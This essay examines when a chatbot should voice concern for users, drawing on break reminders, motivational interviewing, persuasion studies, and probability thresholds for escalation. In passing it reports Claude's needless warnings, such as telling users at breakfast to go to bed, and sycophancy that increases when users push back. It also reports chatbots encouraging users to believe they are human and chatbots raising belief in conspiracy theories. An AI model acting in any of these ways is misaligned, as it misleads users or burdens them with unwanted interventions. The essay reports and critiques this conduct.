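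Whatever the cause, Claude's morning remarks telling users to go to bed are clear false alarms. A friend who says this usually knows what time it is, or can at least see the person. Claude often had neither kind of information, and a user who is told at breakfast to go to sleep has good reason to ignore the next such remark, even if it comes at three in the morning.

OpenAI put its break reminders in the app instead of the model's replies. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown a pop-up during long sessions that reads, "is this a good time for a break?" The user can click to keep chatting or to say that the chat was helpful. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI promised to keep adjusting when the reminders appear. The pop-up at least depends on session length, which the software can measure, and users don't have to argue with it. But OpenAI gave no figures on whether people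 took the breaks, either then or when it listed the reminders among its safety changes that October.

A small study, *FocusBuddy* (2026), gives some idea of what makes such prompts tolerable. It describes a water bottle with a virtual pet that prompts desk workers to look after themselves. The 20 users tended to agree that they had paid more attention to their health habits (an average of 3.6 out of 5), but eight complained of prompts that arrived while they were concentrating, for instance during a presentation or a hard problem. They did not mind being prompted, but wanted to be able to postpone the prompts. One participant said a ten-minute delay felt "like a penalty" because skipping a prompt made the pet sad.

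Twenty people's opinions of their own habits are weak evidence, but the complaint about timing is plausible. Unlike the bottle, a chatbot can see when the user has finished something, so if it mentions a break at all, it should wait until then, for example after a test passes.

### Warnings about relying on a chatbot

Some users come to prefer the chatbot's company to other people's. In a sample conversation that OpenAI published in October 2025, a user says that they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier. The question is the most useful part of the reply because the user might be shy, unhappily married or working nights, and each situation calls for a different response.

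OpenAI reported that its update that month cut unsatisfactory replies involving emotional reliance by 80%. In difficult test conversations on the subject, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Neither figure measures whether users spent more time with their friends.

Such warnings may also be better kept rare. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people assigned to talk to a companion chatbot every day with people assigned to play word games. In a survey four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 chatbot users said they had kept using the chatbot after the last day, compared with 40 of 65 players who had kept playing. This suggests that most people who try a companion don't become dependent on it, so warning all of them would mostly raise false alarms. The result is less reassuring for people who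 seek out a companion because they are lonely, since the researchers decided who got the chatbot.

If a chatbot makes other people seem disappointing, training it to flatter less may help more than a warning. The three-week trial is some evidence for this, but nobody has compared the two remedies.

### How counsellors raise an unwelcome subject

Counsellors who treat heavy drinkers have long had to decide how hard to push people who haven't agreed that they have a problem. Many now use motivational interviewing, which the LEAP method for relatives borrows from. William Miller, the American psychologist who developed motivational interviewing, started from a surprising result in a trial published in 1980. Nine counsellors delivered behavioural therapy to problem drinkers while supervisors ranked the counsellors by empathy. Miller and Rose's *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* reports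 that the ranking accounted for two-thirds of the variation in how much clients drank six months later, far more than the differences between the treatments did.

Addiction counsellors at the time commonly confronted their clients. Miller thought this was a mistake because most people who drink too much have mixed feelings about it. If the counsellor argues for stopping, the client is left to argue for drinking, and may become more convinced by doing so. Miller wanted the client to make the case for change.

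Trainers call the urge to correct people the "righting reflex". *Motivational Interviewing*, a set of training slides on the Massachusetts government's website, advises staff to resist it. They should first find out what the person already knows, tolerate some incorrect information, ask permission before explaining anything, and then ask for the person's reaction.

Suppose a man tells his counsellor that he drinks whisky to help him sleep. She asks what he has noticed about his sleep since he started. He says he falls asleep quickly but is often awake at four. She asks if he would like to hear what alcohol does later in the night, and when he agrees, she explains that it tends to wake people up. Then she asks what he makes of that. If he answers that the whisky may be why he is awake at four, he has made the argument himself.

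A counsellor can listen in this way without agreeing. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), an American government guide, describes acceptance as trying to understand the client's point of view, which is different from endorsing everything the client says. A sycophantic chatbot treats endorsing what the user says as if it were the same as acceptance.

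The counsellor using this method has a direction in mind and dwells on whatever the client says in favour of change, which a chatbot should be wary of copying. This is defensible with someone who came for help with drinking, and SAMHSA insists that nothing counts as a goal until the client says so. But the user in case C hasn't asked to be reconciled with anyone, and a chatbot that gently drew out happy memories of the sister would be steering them less noticeably than by objecting openly. It can borrow the questions and the request for permission, but it should not listen selectively.

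### Does confrontation backfire?

The best-known test is a 1993 trial by Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*. They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a check-up in a confrontational style, a check-up in a client-centred style, or a waiting list. The same counsellors used both styles. According to Miller and Rose, clients in the client-centred sessions spoke in favour of change about twice as much and resisted half as much. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later, with a correlation of 0.65.

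The two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking, though people often cite that correlation as proof that confrontation makes drinking worse. The correlation may have arisen because counsellors confronted the most stubborn clients most. With about 14 people in each group, the trial could have been too small to detect a real difference between the styles. Because people were randomly assigned, it does show that confrontation made them argue back, a response related to what psychologists call reactance.

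Later research supports a similarly modest conclusion. *A meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process* (2018) covers 36 studies with 3,025 participants. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarises its results as showing that clients argued more against change when counsellors advised, confronted or directed them, and that clients who argued more against change did slightly worse. The recommended techniques were associated with more arguments for change but also with more arguments against it, which is a problem for the theory. The analysis found no support for the idea that the counsellor's empathy and general attitude produce the benefit.

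In trials on alcohol and drugs, motivational interviewing seems to work better than no treatment for a while, but little or no better than other active treatments. A chatbot that adopts it will probably argue less with its users, but we shouldn't expect it to change their behavior much.

How people respond to confrontation also depends on who confronts them. *Relatives' Perspectives on What Works to Reduce Problematic Alcohol Use* cites studies in which people rebelled against hostile confrontation but found confrontation helpful from family and friends they trusted, especially if they were drinking or using drugs heavily. This gives some support to the idea that a chatbot should speak up as a frank friend would, but the studies concerned human friends and relatives.

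### The message to the sister

Suppose the user in case C pastes in the family's group chat and writes, "She didn't even come to Dad's funeral. She's a narcissist. Tell her we're done." Before objecting, the chatbot should work out whether it knows a fact the user lacks, has heard only one side, or simply has different values.

The group chat may contain a fact that the user has missed. If an aunt wrote that week that the sister was in hospital, the chatbot should mention it, because the user would almost certainly want to know before sending the message. Soft paternalism allows this much, since the chatbot is only making sure the choice is informed. Asking permission first would be pointless, because "Would you like to know something about that week?" already reveals that something happened. But the chatbot can still ask what the user thinks of it, since they may already have known and be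 angry because the sister missed the wedding too.

The word "narcissist" is a different matter, because the chatbot has only the user's account of the sister. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives a model the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and checks whether it tells both people that they are in the right. In one example, a child is angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In case C, the chatbot can apply the same test by considering what it would have told the sister if she had written first. If it would have sympathised with her just as readily, it shouldn't endorse the label. It can say that it has heard only one side and suggest a draft that sticks to what happened, such as "You weren't at Dad's funeral and I can't get past it", which is also harder for the sister to dismiss than a diagnosis.

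The user may also believe that someone who skips a parent's funeral is no longer family. Many people would disagree, but no fact about the hospital or the sister's side of the story would settle the question. The chatbot has nothing to correct and should write the message.

A chatbot can accept the user's decision and still object to part of the plan. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose daughter became ill after the landlord ignored mould for six months. The tenant wants to ruin the landlord's ratings by posting reviews from several accounts. The recommended reply acknowledges that the anger makes sense, but distinguishes an honest review from fake ones and suggests contacting the housing authorities. Similarly, if the user in case C wanted to copy the message to the sister's employer, the chatbot could help with the break but object to involving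 the employer.

The reply could be short: "I'm sorry. That sounds like an awful week. Your aunt wrote on the Tuesday that your sister was in hospital. Had you seen that? I've only heard your side, so I've kept the draft to what happened and left out 'narcissist', but it's your message and you can put it back." The draft would follow immediately, so the user would get it without having to answer the question first.

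If the user replies that the sister always has an excuse, the chatbot shouldn't start agreeing that she makes excuses or bring up the hospital again. Claude is sycophantic more often when users push back, which shows how easily a model can start agreeing. The user has the right to decide whether to send the message, but that doesn't change what the aunt wrote.

### Past midnight

In case D, the user probably knows what time it is and that people need sleep, so the chatbot adds nothing by mentioning either. It is more likely to know something useful about the work. For example, the user may have undone the same change three times in the past hour, or be about to run a script that deletes customer records without a backup. The chatbot should point these things out at any time of day, and it can do so without mentioning tiredness.

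Whether fixing the bug tonight is worth a bad morning depends on the user's values, so the chatbot should leave that decision to them. It can say more if the user writes, "I'm wrecked but I can't leave it like this." The user has then raised the subject and given a reason to stop and a reason to continue, which is when a counsellor's approach fits best. The chatbot could ask what would have to work before they would be happy to stop, and offer to write a note of where things stand for tomorrow. If the user answers "not now", it should go back to the bug and not raise the subject again that night.

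## Do people take a challenge from a machine differently than from a person?

Most advice on voicing concern comes from counsellors, doctors and friends, so a developer who uses it needs to know whether people react to a machine in the same way. Suppose the user in case C has a cousin who also reads the family's group chat. The cousin and a chatbot could point out in the same words that the sister was in hospital the week of the funeral, and the user might accept it from one but resent it from the other.

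Researchers can test this in two ways. In a label experiment, everyone reads replies from the same source, but some participants are told that an AI wrote them and others that a person did. Any difference in their reactions then comes from what they believe about the writer. In a live comparison, some participants deal with a real AI and others with a real person, so the replies differ too. Label experiments are most useful to a company that discloses that its chatbot is a machine, because they show how the disclosure itself affects users' reactions. A user deciding whether to ask a chatbot or a relative would learn more from a live comparison.

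### Arguing about facts

Much of the evidence concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), their belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group that chatted about something else. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. When the researchers asked participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, their belief had not risen again.

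The exact figures need some caution. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan wrote for the journal *Science* that the public dataset contained stray rows and that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, covering 2,044 believers, and still report a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

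The same team then tried to find out why the conversations work by changing one feature at a time and measuring how far belief fell (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*).

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard: the AI argues against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| The AI aims to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI writes about half as much | 13.8 |
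| The researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The researchers warn participants that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI tries to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one, changing people's beliefs about a third as much, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points. In that version, the AI still told people that the theory was false, but it relied more on stories and on the harm such beliefs do to others. It resembles a chatbot that voices concern without giving its reasons.

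In a second experiment, one tailored message from a chatbot lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic. This gives some support for raising a doubt once, with good reasons, and not pressing it further.

The message has to address what the person believes. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed there was fraud in the 2020 election. Those who discussed their own claims with an AI lost more confidence in them than those who only read that the claims were incorrect. This result also supports naming the faulty step in case B.

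These are large effects for a few minutes of conversation, but most people did not change sides. In the standard version in the table, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6, and only about one in six of those who had leaned towards believing the theory ended up leaning against it. A chatbot's success in changing someone's mind is no evidence that it was right. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that chatbots could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and that people trusted the ones arguing for a theory more.

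### Whether the arguer seems human

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told 955 people that they were talking to either an AI or an "expert", but GPT-4o wrote all the replies. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims by about 5, whichever label people saw. A more human tone made no difference either.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers never said that the expert was human. In their comments at the end, only 45% of that group clearly described the expert as a person, and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell.

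In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived* (2026), Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues recruited people who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. They told some participants to expect a debate with a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. In fact, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies, with artificial delays and the occasional spelling mistake. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 13.8 points under the human label and by 7.9 under the AI label.

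The researchers had predicted the opposite, so they are unlikely to have designed the experiment to get this result. But they removed 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that their partner was human, so those who remained may have been more trusting than the people in the other group. The researchers also had the model rewrite its replies in a blunter, more human style, which may have seemed odd coming from an AI.

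Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Boissin's because health matters more to people than most conspiracy theories do, or because people grew warier of AI between the two studies. Earlier research is mixed. Boissin and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis that found no consistent advantage for human sources over AI, but also a newer working paper in which corrections persuaded people more when they were attributed to a human expert. On this evidence, telling people that a chatbot is a machine reduces its effect on their beliefs by somewhere between nothing and about half.

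Impartiality may matter more than being human. Ballot's participants rated the supposed person as more neutral than the AI, and this difference accounted statistically for about two-thirds of the gap, although being persuaded by someone may also lead people to rate them as neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people led to see a chatbot as biased were less likely to find it persuasive and less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A user who suspects that a warning exists to protect the company might discount it in the same way.

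A chatbot can change people's minds even if they don't trust AI much, though trust helps. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with about two more points of belief change. People with fairly low trust still changed their beliefs by 10.7 points.

None of these experiments included a real person arguing against the theory. Costello and colleagues suspect that people could do as well if they could supply comparable evidence, but few people can do that for any theory a stranger names. The chatbot's advantage is mostly that it can draw on more information. It may well be better than the cousin at finding the error in a proof in case B, but in case C it lacks what the cousin has learned from knowing the sister for years.

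### Reactance

People sometimes resist advice simply because someone is pressing it on them. In 1966 the American psychologist Jack Brehm argued that when we feel someone is threatening our freedom to choose, we become motivated to restore it. He called this motive reactance. A user who reads "You mustn't send that message" may want to send it more than before, look for holes in the argument, or decide the adviser is a fool. The theory predicts more reactance when the freedom matters more to the person and when the pressure is heavier. Anderson and colleagues cite Brehm when they warn that heavy-handed guidance from an AI can put users off.

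In a study by Ballot and colleagues, participants who thought a message came from an AI were more likely to feel that it had tried to force its opinion on them or make a decision for them than those who thought the same kind of message came from a person. The AI label also hurt people's self-image more. Both differences were small, and neither clearly explained why the AI persuaded people less. The researchers had expected a machine to pose less of a threat, partly because it is hard to lose face in front of software, and partly because robots and on-screen agents with fewer social cues, such as a face or a voice, had provoked less reactance in earlier experiments.

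These results don't necessarily conflict, because the older experiments compared more and less humanlike machines, while Ballot and colleagues compared a machine with a supposed person. People may react socially to a machine with a face and a name as they would to a person, but without giving it the same benefit of the doubt. Either way, developers have little reason to make a chatbot seem more human in the hope of softening its challenges.

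Being open about the aim of a conversation doesn't seem to reduce its effect much, judging by the versions with a warning or a debate. However, conspiracy theories are an easy test for reactance, because someone who changes their mind about the Kennedy assassination doesn't have to do anything differently the next day. The user in case C is about to act on a family decision they consider theirs to make, so Brehm's theory predicts more resistance there than in any of these experiments.

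Soothing phrases don't reliably help. Branch and Covaci's *Who Cares?* describes research on a vaccination chatbot that used empathetic wording meant to support people's autonomy. When the chatbot failed more often to answer their questions, this wording made people feel less autonomous. A phrase like "It's entirely your decision" is probably helpful alongside a useful answer but annoying in place of one.

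### Confiding in a machine

In case A, the chatbot has to find out what the user meant before it can challenge anything. Being a machine may help it do that. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues asked people to talk about their health with a virtual interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that software controlled the interviewer, and others that a colleague in the next room, who could see and hear them, controlled it. Separately, they varied whether a person or a program really controlled it, so the study was both a label experiment and a live comparison.

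Among the 154 people whose results the researchers kept, those who believed they were talking to software felt less reluctant to disclose personal information and did less to manage the impression they made. Whether a person was actually in control affected neither result. Gale Lucas led a companion study, also from 2014. Health Exec's *Patients share more with virtual docs* reports that people who believed they were talking to software also showed their sadness more intensely, and that observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

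Gratch and colleagues also cite older research in which people answered questions about suicidal thoughts more honestly when a computer asked than in a traditional assessment, and felt better about the process. If a chatbot asked plainly, the user in case A might therefore tell it something they would not tell a relative.

This advantage may come from anonymity rather than from the machine itself. Lucas described the effect to USC Today as a difference between what people will admit in person and anonymously. The participants who held back thought a stranger was watching them through a camera, which would make most people guarded. A user who learns that company staff may read flagged conversations is in a similar position, so users could be less candid with a chatbot that can alert other people.

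People may also feel differently about medical chatbots than they did about a virtual interviewer in a laboratory. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (2026), Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with a doctor in the room, 4.23 with a doctor typing on a computer, and 3.85 with a chatbot.

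The difference between the chatbot and the typing doctor could be due to chance. It is also a poor test of whether the label matters, because most of the people who saw the doctor's messages thought they came from a machine. The evidence is stronger that people expected to disclose more to a doctor in the room than to a chatbot. But they were predicting what they would do in an imagined visit, whereas the 2014 participants answered real questions about themselves.

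Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions in which people said they confided in a chatbot because it didn't judge them and they didn't feel like a burden. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* reports much the same reasons. People who post about confiding in chatbots are more likely than others to like it, so these discussions don't show how most users feel.

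### Sympathy and criticism

AI can write sympathetic replies very well, but their value depends more on who people think wrote them. Boissin and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), who found that AI could help people feel heard, but labeling the replies as AI reduced the effect. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* similarly reports that replies written by AI made participants feel closer to their partner than replies written by people did, but only when participants thought a person had written them.

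*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) comes nearest to explaining this. In nine studies with more than 6,000 people, AI wrote the replies, which were labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they were labeled as human. This difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care.

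People sometimes react only slightly worse to a message when they think it came from a machine. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* found that labeling a reply to a patient as AI-written lowered satisfaction by only 0.13 points on a five-point scale, compared with a human label. Overall, 78% of people were satisfied with messages they thought came from a computer and 82% with those they thought came from a person. This result may not apply to challenges, because patients often write to a clinic for information, which they can use whoever sends it.

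Warmth from a machine still has value. Branch and Covaci cite research in which empathetic cues improved people's attitudes to chatbots and their willingness to use them, especially for sensitive health topics. When people know they are talking to a machine, a kind reply can be better than a flat one, even if it means less than the same words from a friend.

Criticism of what someone has done is closer to case C than sympathy or conspiracy theories are. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment on feedback about employees' work at a company. AI could improve the quality of the feedback and with it employees' performance, but telling employees that the feedback came from an AI had a negative effect. That effect was smaller for people who had been at the company longer. An employee can use a precise comment about a sales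 call even if they dislike its source, but it is less clear that the same is true of a comment about a sister.

People also judge machines by whether the strength of an objection matches the seriousness of the offence. *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) studied how people saw robots that rejected unethical commands. When a robot's wording was too strong or too mild for the command, people found it harsh or oddly polite and liked it less. People could react the same way to a chatbot that responds to a user's bitter message to a sister in the tone it would use for a threat.

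None of these experiments compared a chatbot's unprompted expression of worry about someone with the same remark from a person, so any conclusion about such remarks is an inference. Apart from Ballot's result, a machine seems to be at relatively little disadvantage compared with a person when it argues from evidence, and at a greater disadvantage when its words depend on the speaker's feelings.

Most participants were also calm adults paid to take part. Even among them, the conspiracy conversations worked less well on people with more at stake. In the 2024 experiments, belief fell by only 5.8 points among those who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. The user in case B has much more at stake and might resist a machine far more than these participants did, or trust it far more because it has been their only company.

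### Is "I'm worried about you" honest?

A friend who says "I'm worried about you" is reporting a feeling and implying that there is reason for concern. A chatbot can be right about the reason even if it has no feelings. Whether software can feel anything is disputed, and a chatbot's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence, because a model trained on human writing can produce them whether or not it feels anything.

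A chatbot's expression of worry can be defended as a convention, like a receptionist telling the fortieth caller of the day "I'm sorry to hear that." The receptionist isn't lying, because callers know roughly how much to read into the phrase, and most chatbot users know this too. But some users are lonely or half believe that the chatbot is a person, and chatbots sometimes encourage that belief, as those in Moore's study did. These users may take the worry literally and feel that they owe the chatbot something in return.

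Branch and Covaci show how much wording can imply. They gave two versions of an OpenAI model the same message from an imagined user who hasn't slept for days, thinks everyone would be better off without them, doesn't want to call anyone, and asks the chatbot to stay. The warm version's reply begins, "I'm really glad you told me this", and offers to stay in the conversation. The neutral version tells the user that their message "indicates acute distress and possible risk of self-harm". Both recommend emergency or crisis services and offer to help write to someone the user trusts.

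The neutral reply sounds impersonal, and someone who has just asked for company could easily feel dismissed by it. Branch and Covaci argue that the warm reply implies a promise of company that the chatbot can't keep once the session ends. They recommend a brief acknowledgement followed by clear steps towards human help. They haven't tested these replies on users, so their argument is about what the words commit the chatbot to, not how people react.

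A chatbot can be warm without claiming to feel anything. For example, "That sounds like a miserable night" is about the user. A simple test is whether a sentence would still be true if the speaker felt nothing.

| Case | Claims a feeling | Gives a reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| A | "I'm so worried about you." | "People sometimes say that when they're exhausted, and sometimes when they're thinking about suicide. Which is closer for you tonight?" |
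| B | "I'm frightened for you." | "Three hours of sleep since Sunday would affect anyone's judgment, and it's worth calling a doctor about today." |
| C | "It breaks my heart to see you lose her." | "Your aunt wrote that she was in hospital that week." |

The user can also answer the sentences on the right, for example by saying that they did sleep last night or that the aunt got the week wrong. If a chatbot says its heart is breaking, the user can only reassure it, and a person in distress shouldn't have to do that.

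A chatbot that writes "I'm worried about how little you've slept" is hardly deceiving an ordinary adult, particularly if it gives the reason in the same sentence. The shorter phrase is also easier for an exhausted person to take in than a careful one. The case for plainer wording gets stronger the more a user relies on the chatbot for company.

In the study of closeness, the AI's replies contained more self-disclosure than people's replies did, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. An honest chatbot can't make its concern more welcome in this way, because it has no experiences like a childhood or divorce to talk about and would have to invent them. Self-disclosure might not work anyway once people know they are talking to a machine. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes mixed results for machines that disclose their own feelings. One encouraged users to share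 deeper thoughts over time, while another disclosed a great deal and still failed to create intimacy.

### Who is a chatbot to object?

Even if everything the chatbot tells the user in case C is true, the user can still ask whether the chatbot has any right to say it. Philosophers who write about blame call the right to criticise someone "standing", and a person can lack it even when the criticism is correct.

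A friend earns the right to object partly by having something to lose. The cousin who objects to the message risks an argument with someone they will see at the next family gathering. Because people don't usually start arguments over trivial things, the user has some reason to think the matter is serious. A chatbot loses nothing by objecting, so the user can't infer that from its objection alone.

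But people with nothing at stake warn one another all the time. The bystander at Mill's unsafe bridge is a stranger who will get home safely either way, and nobody would ask for credentials before listening. A doctor who warns a patient may have forgotten them by evening. Some remarks need more standing than others. A chatbot needs none to mention what the aunt wrote, but to tell the user that they are being cruel to their sister, it would need something like the cousin's place in the family, which it doesn't have and shouldn't pretend to have.

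Someone who helped cause a problem is also badly placed to criticise it. A chatbot that has praised the discovery in case B for weeks is in that position, so it has another reason to admit that it agreed too quickly. A company whose app encourages long sessions has a similar difficulty with case D.

Memory matters most in case A, because the chatbot may have no record of the conversation the next day. Claude Opus 5 told a suicidal user that it wasn't going anywhere, which was true only while the user kept the conversation open. A counsellor at 988 may not remember every caller either, but the centre can arrange for someone to ring back. A chatbot without such a service can say so and ask who else could check on the user: "I can keep talking with you tonight, but I can't check on you tomorrow. Who could?"

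## How sure should a chatbot be before it speaks, or tells someone else?

A chatbot almost never knows that a user needs help and can only estimate how likely it is. How high the estimate must be before the chatbot acts depends on the action. A slight suspicion is enough to justify asking the user a question, but sending police to their home requires far more certainty.

### A rule for acting on a guess

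Decision theory has a simple rule for this kind of problem. Let p be the probability that the user really needs a certain response. Let B be the benefit of giving it to someone who needs it, and C the cost of giving it to someone who doesn't, both compared with saying nothing. On average the response gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so the chatbot should give it when

p > C / (B + C).

If responding to a real problem would do as much good as responding to a false alarm would do harm, the chatbot should be more than 50% sure the problem is real before it responds. If the benefit is much larger than the harm, a small probability is enough.

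More intrusive responses do more harm to people who don't need them, so they require a higher probability that the user does. The table shows how the threshold rises if B stays at 20. The values are invented for illustration.

| Response | Cost if the user didn't need it (C) | Probability required |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 1 | about 5% |
| Give a referral and end the conversation | 5 | 20% |
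| Notify a friend the user chose in advance | 20 | 50% |
| Send the police | 180 | 90% |

B is the average improvement a response makes for someone at risk, and it is easy to overestimate. Most people at risk tonight will survive the night whatever the chatbot writes, and many will ignore a referral, so a response that seldom works has a much smaller B than the danger suggests. If we instead weighed a whole life against the annoyance to other users, every threshold would fall close to zero. B also varies between responses, because a friend who comes round can help in ways that a question from the chatbot can't.

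In case D, a reminder to sleep probably helps a tired user about as much as it annoys a rested one, so the chatbot would have to be more than half sure that the user needs it. The rule is less useful in case C, where nobody can say what the user "needs" to hear, so it is unclear what p would measure.

### A worked example

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week, and 0.15% of them are at risk, which is OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The other numbers here are illustrative. A detector catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The chatbot then asks each flagged user whether they are thinking about suicide. Of the flagged users who are at risk, 70% say yes, as do 2% of the other flagged users, perhaps because they misread the question or are testing the chatbot.

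| Group | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% |
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Flagged, and say yes when asked | 945 | 200 | 83% |
| Flagged, and say no when asked | 405 | 9,785 | 4% |

The detector is wrong about seven of every eight people it flags. People who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, so even a 1% error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

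A 12% chance is enough to justify a question, which needs only about 5%, but not a referral that ends the conversation, which needs 20%. Giving that referral to everyone flagged would produce 27,000 units of benefit (1,350 × 20) and 49,925 units of harm (9,985 × 5). Asking everyone flagged a question would produce only 9,985 units of harm.

A yes to the question is strong evidence, because people at risk are 35 times as likely as others to say yes (70% against 2%). It therefore multiplies the odds that the user is at risk by 35, from about 1:7 to nearly 5:1. The chatbot can then make a referral with some confidence, and it has annoyed far fewer people than if it had begun with one.

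If a user says no, the probability that they are at risk falls to about 4%, slightly too low to justify asking again straight away. But the group who say no still includes 405 of the original 1,500 people at risk, more than a quarter. A user who has said no is still about 26 times as likely to be at risk as an average user, so one more worrying remark could justify another question.

Reducing false flags matters more here than catching the last few people at risk. If the detector caught all 1,500, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 12% to 13%. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others instead of 1%, the share would rise to 57%. If it wrongly flagged 5%, fewer than 3% of flags would be correct, and on these numbers even asking the user a question would no longer be worthwhile.

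### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses across different people, so a large enough benefit to some users could justify revealing almost anything about the others. We don't usually treat confidences like that. A doctor who tells a patient's employer that the patient is depressed has wronged the patient, even if such disclosures do good on average. The right to confidentiality hardly affects whether a chatbot should ask the user a question, but it matters a great deal once the chatbot's company tells someone else.

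The rule also treats each alarm as if it were the only one. If a detector wrongly flagged a random 1% of users who weren't at risk each week, about 41% of users who were never at risk would get at least one false alarm in a year. Real errors aren't random, so a crime novelist or a hospice nurse might set off the detector every week, while most people never would. Each needless question also makes the next one easier to ignore, as with Claude's advice at breakfast time to go to bed. A chatbot that remembers that a user is writing a crime novel can avoid some of these questions.

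Finally, people can hide how they feel. In the example, 70% answer honestly, but that share may change because it depends on what people think will happen if they say yes.

### Reading more than one message

The user's earlier messages can also give a chatbot better evidence. In case A, the sentence is more worrying if the user wrote yesterday that nobody would miss them, and less worrying if they mentioned a newborn baby. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect warning signs that appear gradually, within one conversation or across several.

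A separate model writes what OpenAI calls safety summaries, which are short factual notes that carry earlier signs of danger to the user or other people into later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and does not intend them as a general memory of the user. The work so far covers self-harm and harm to others, so the summaries would not help in case B.

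OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations in which the danger became clear only over time. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. When the signs were spread across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The equivalent gains for harm to others were 16% and 52%. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

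More context doesn't always improve the estimate. Two bleak jokes from someone who jokes that way every day are hardly more worrying than one. A note that recorded the jokes but not the habit would make that person look more at risk than they are. In OpenAI's evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them contain mistakes.

Keeping notes across conversations also reduces privacy. People sometimes open a new conversation to leave the old one behind. Someone who wrote about suicide on Monday might find ChatGPT unusually guarded about a history essay on Thursday, without knowing why. OpenAI's announcement describes no way for users to read or correct the notes.

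Governments can ask for stored data as well. OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62. In the first half of 2026 it received 146, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. These are tiny numbers for a service with a billion users, and they don't show that anyone has asked for a safety summary. Still, a company can't hand over a note it has deleted, which is a good reason to keep such notes only briefly.

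### How often are the alarms false?

The worked example depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, and OpenAI did not report one with its new safeguards. The closest evidence it reported was a test on everyday chats, in which users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without safety summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make the average conversation worse. But a fault that affected one user in a hundred would barely show up in such a comparison, and in the worked example a 1% error rate was enough to make most of the flags wrong.

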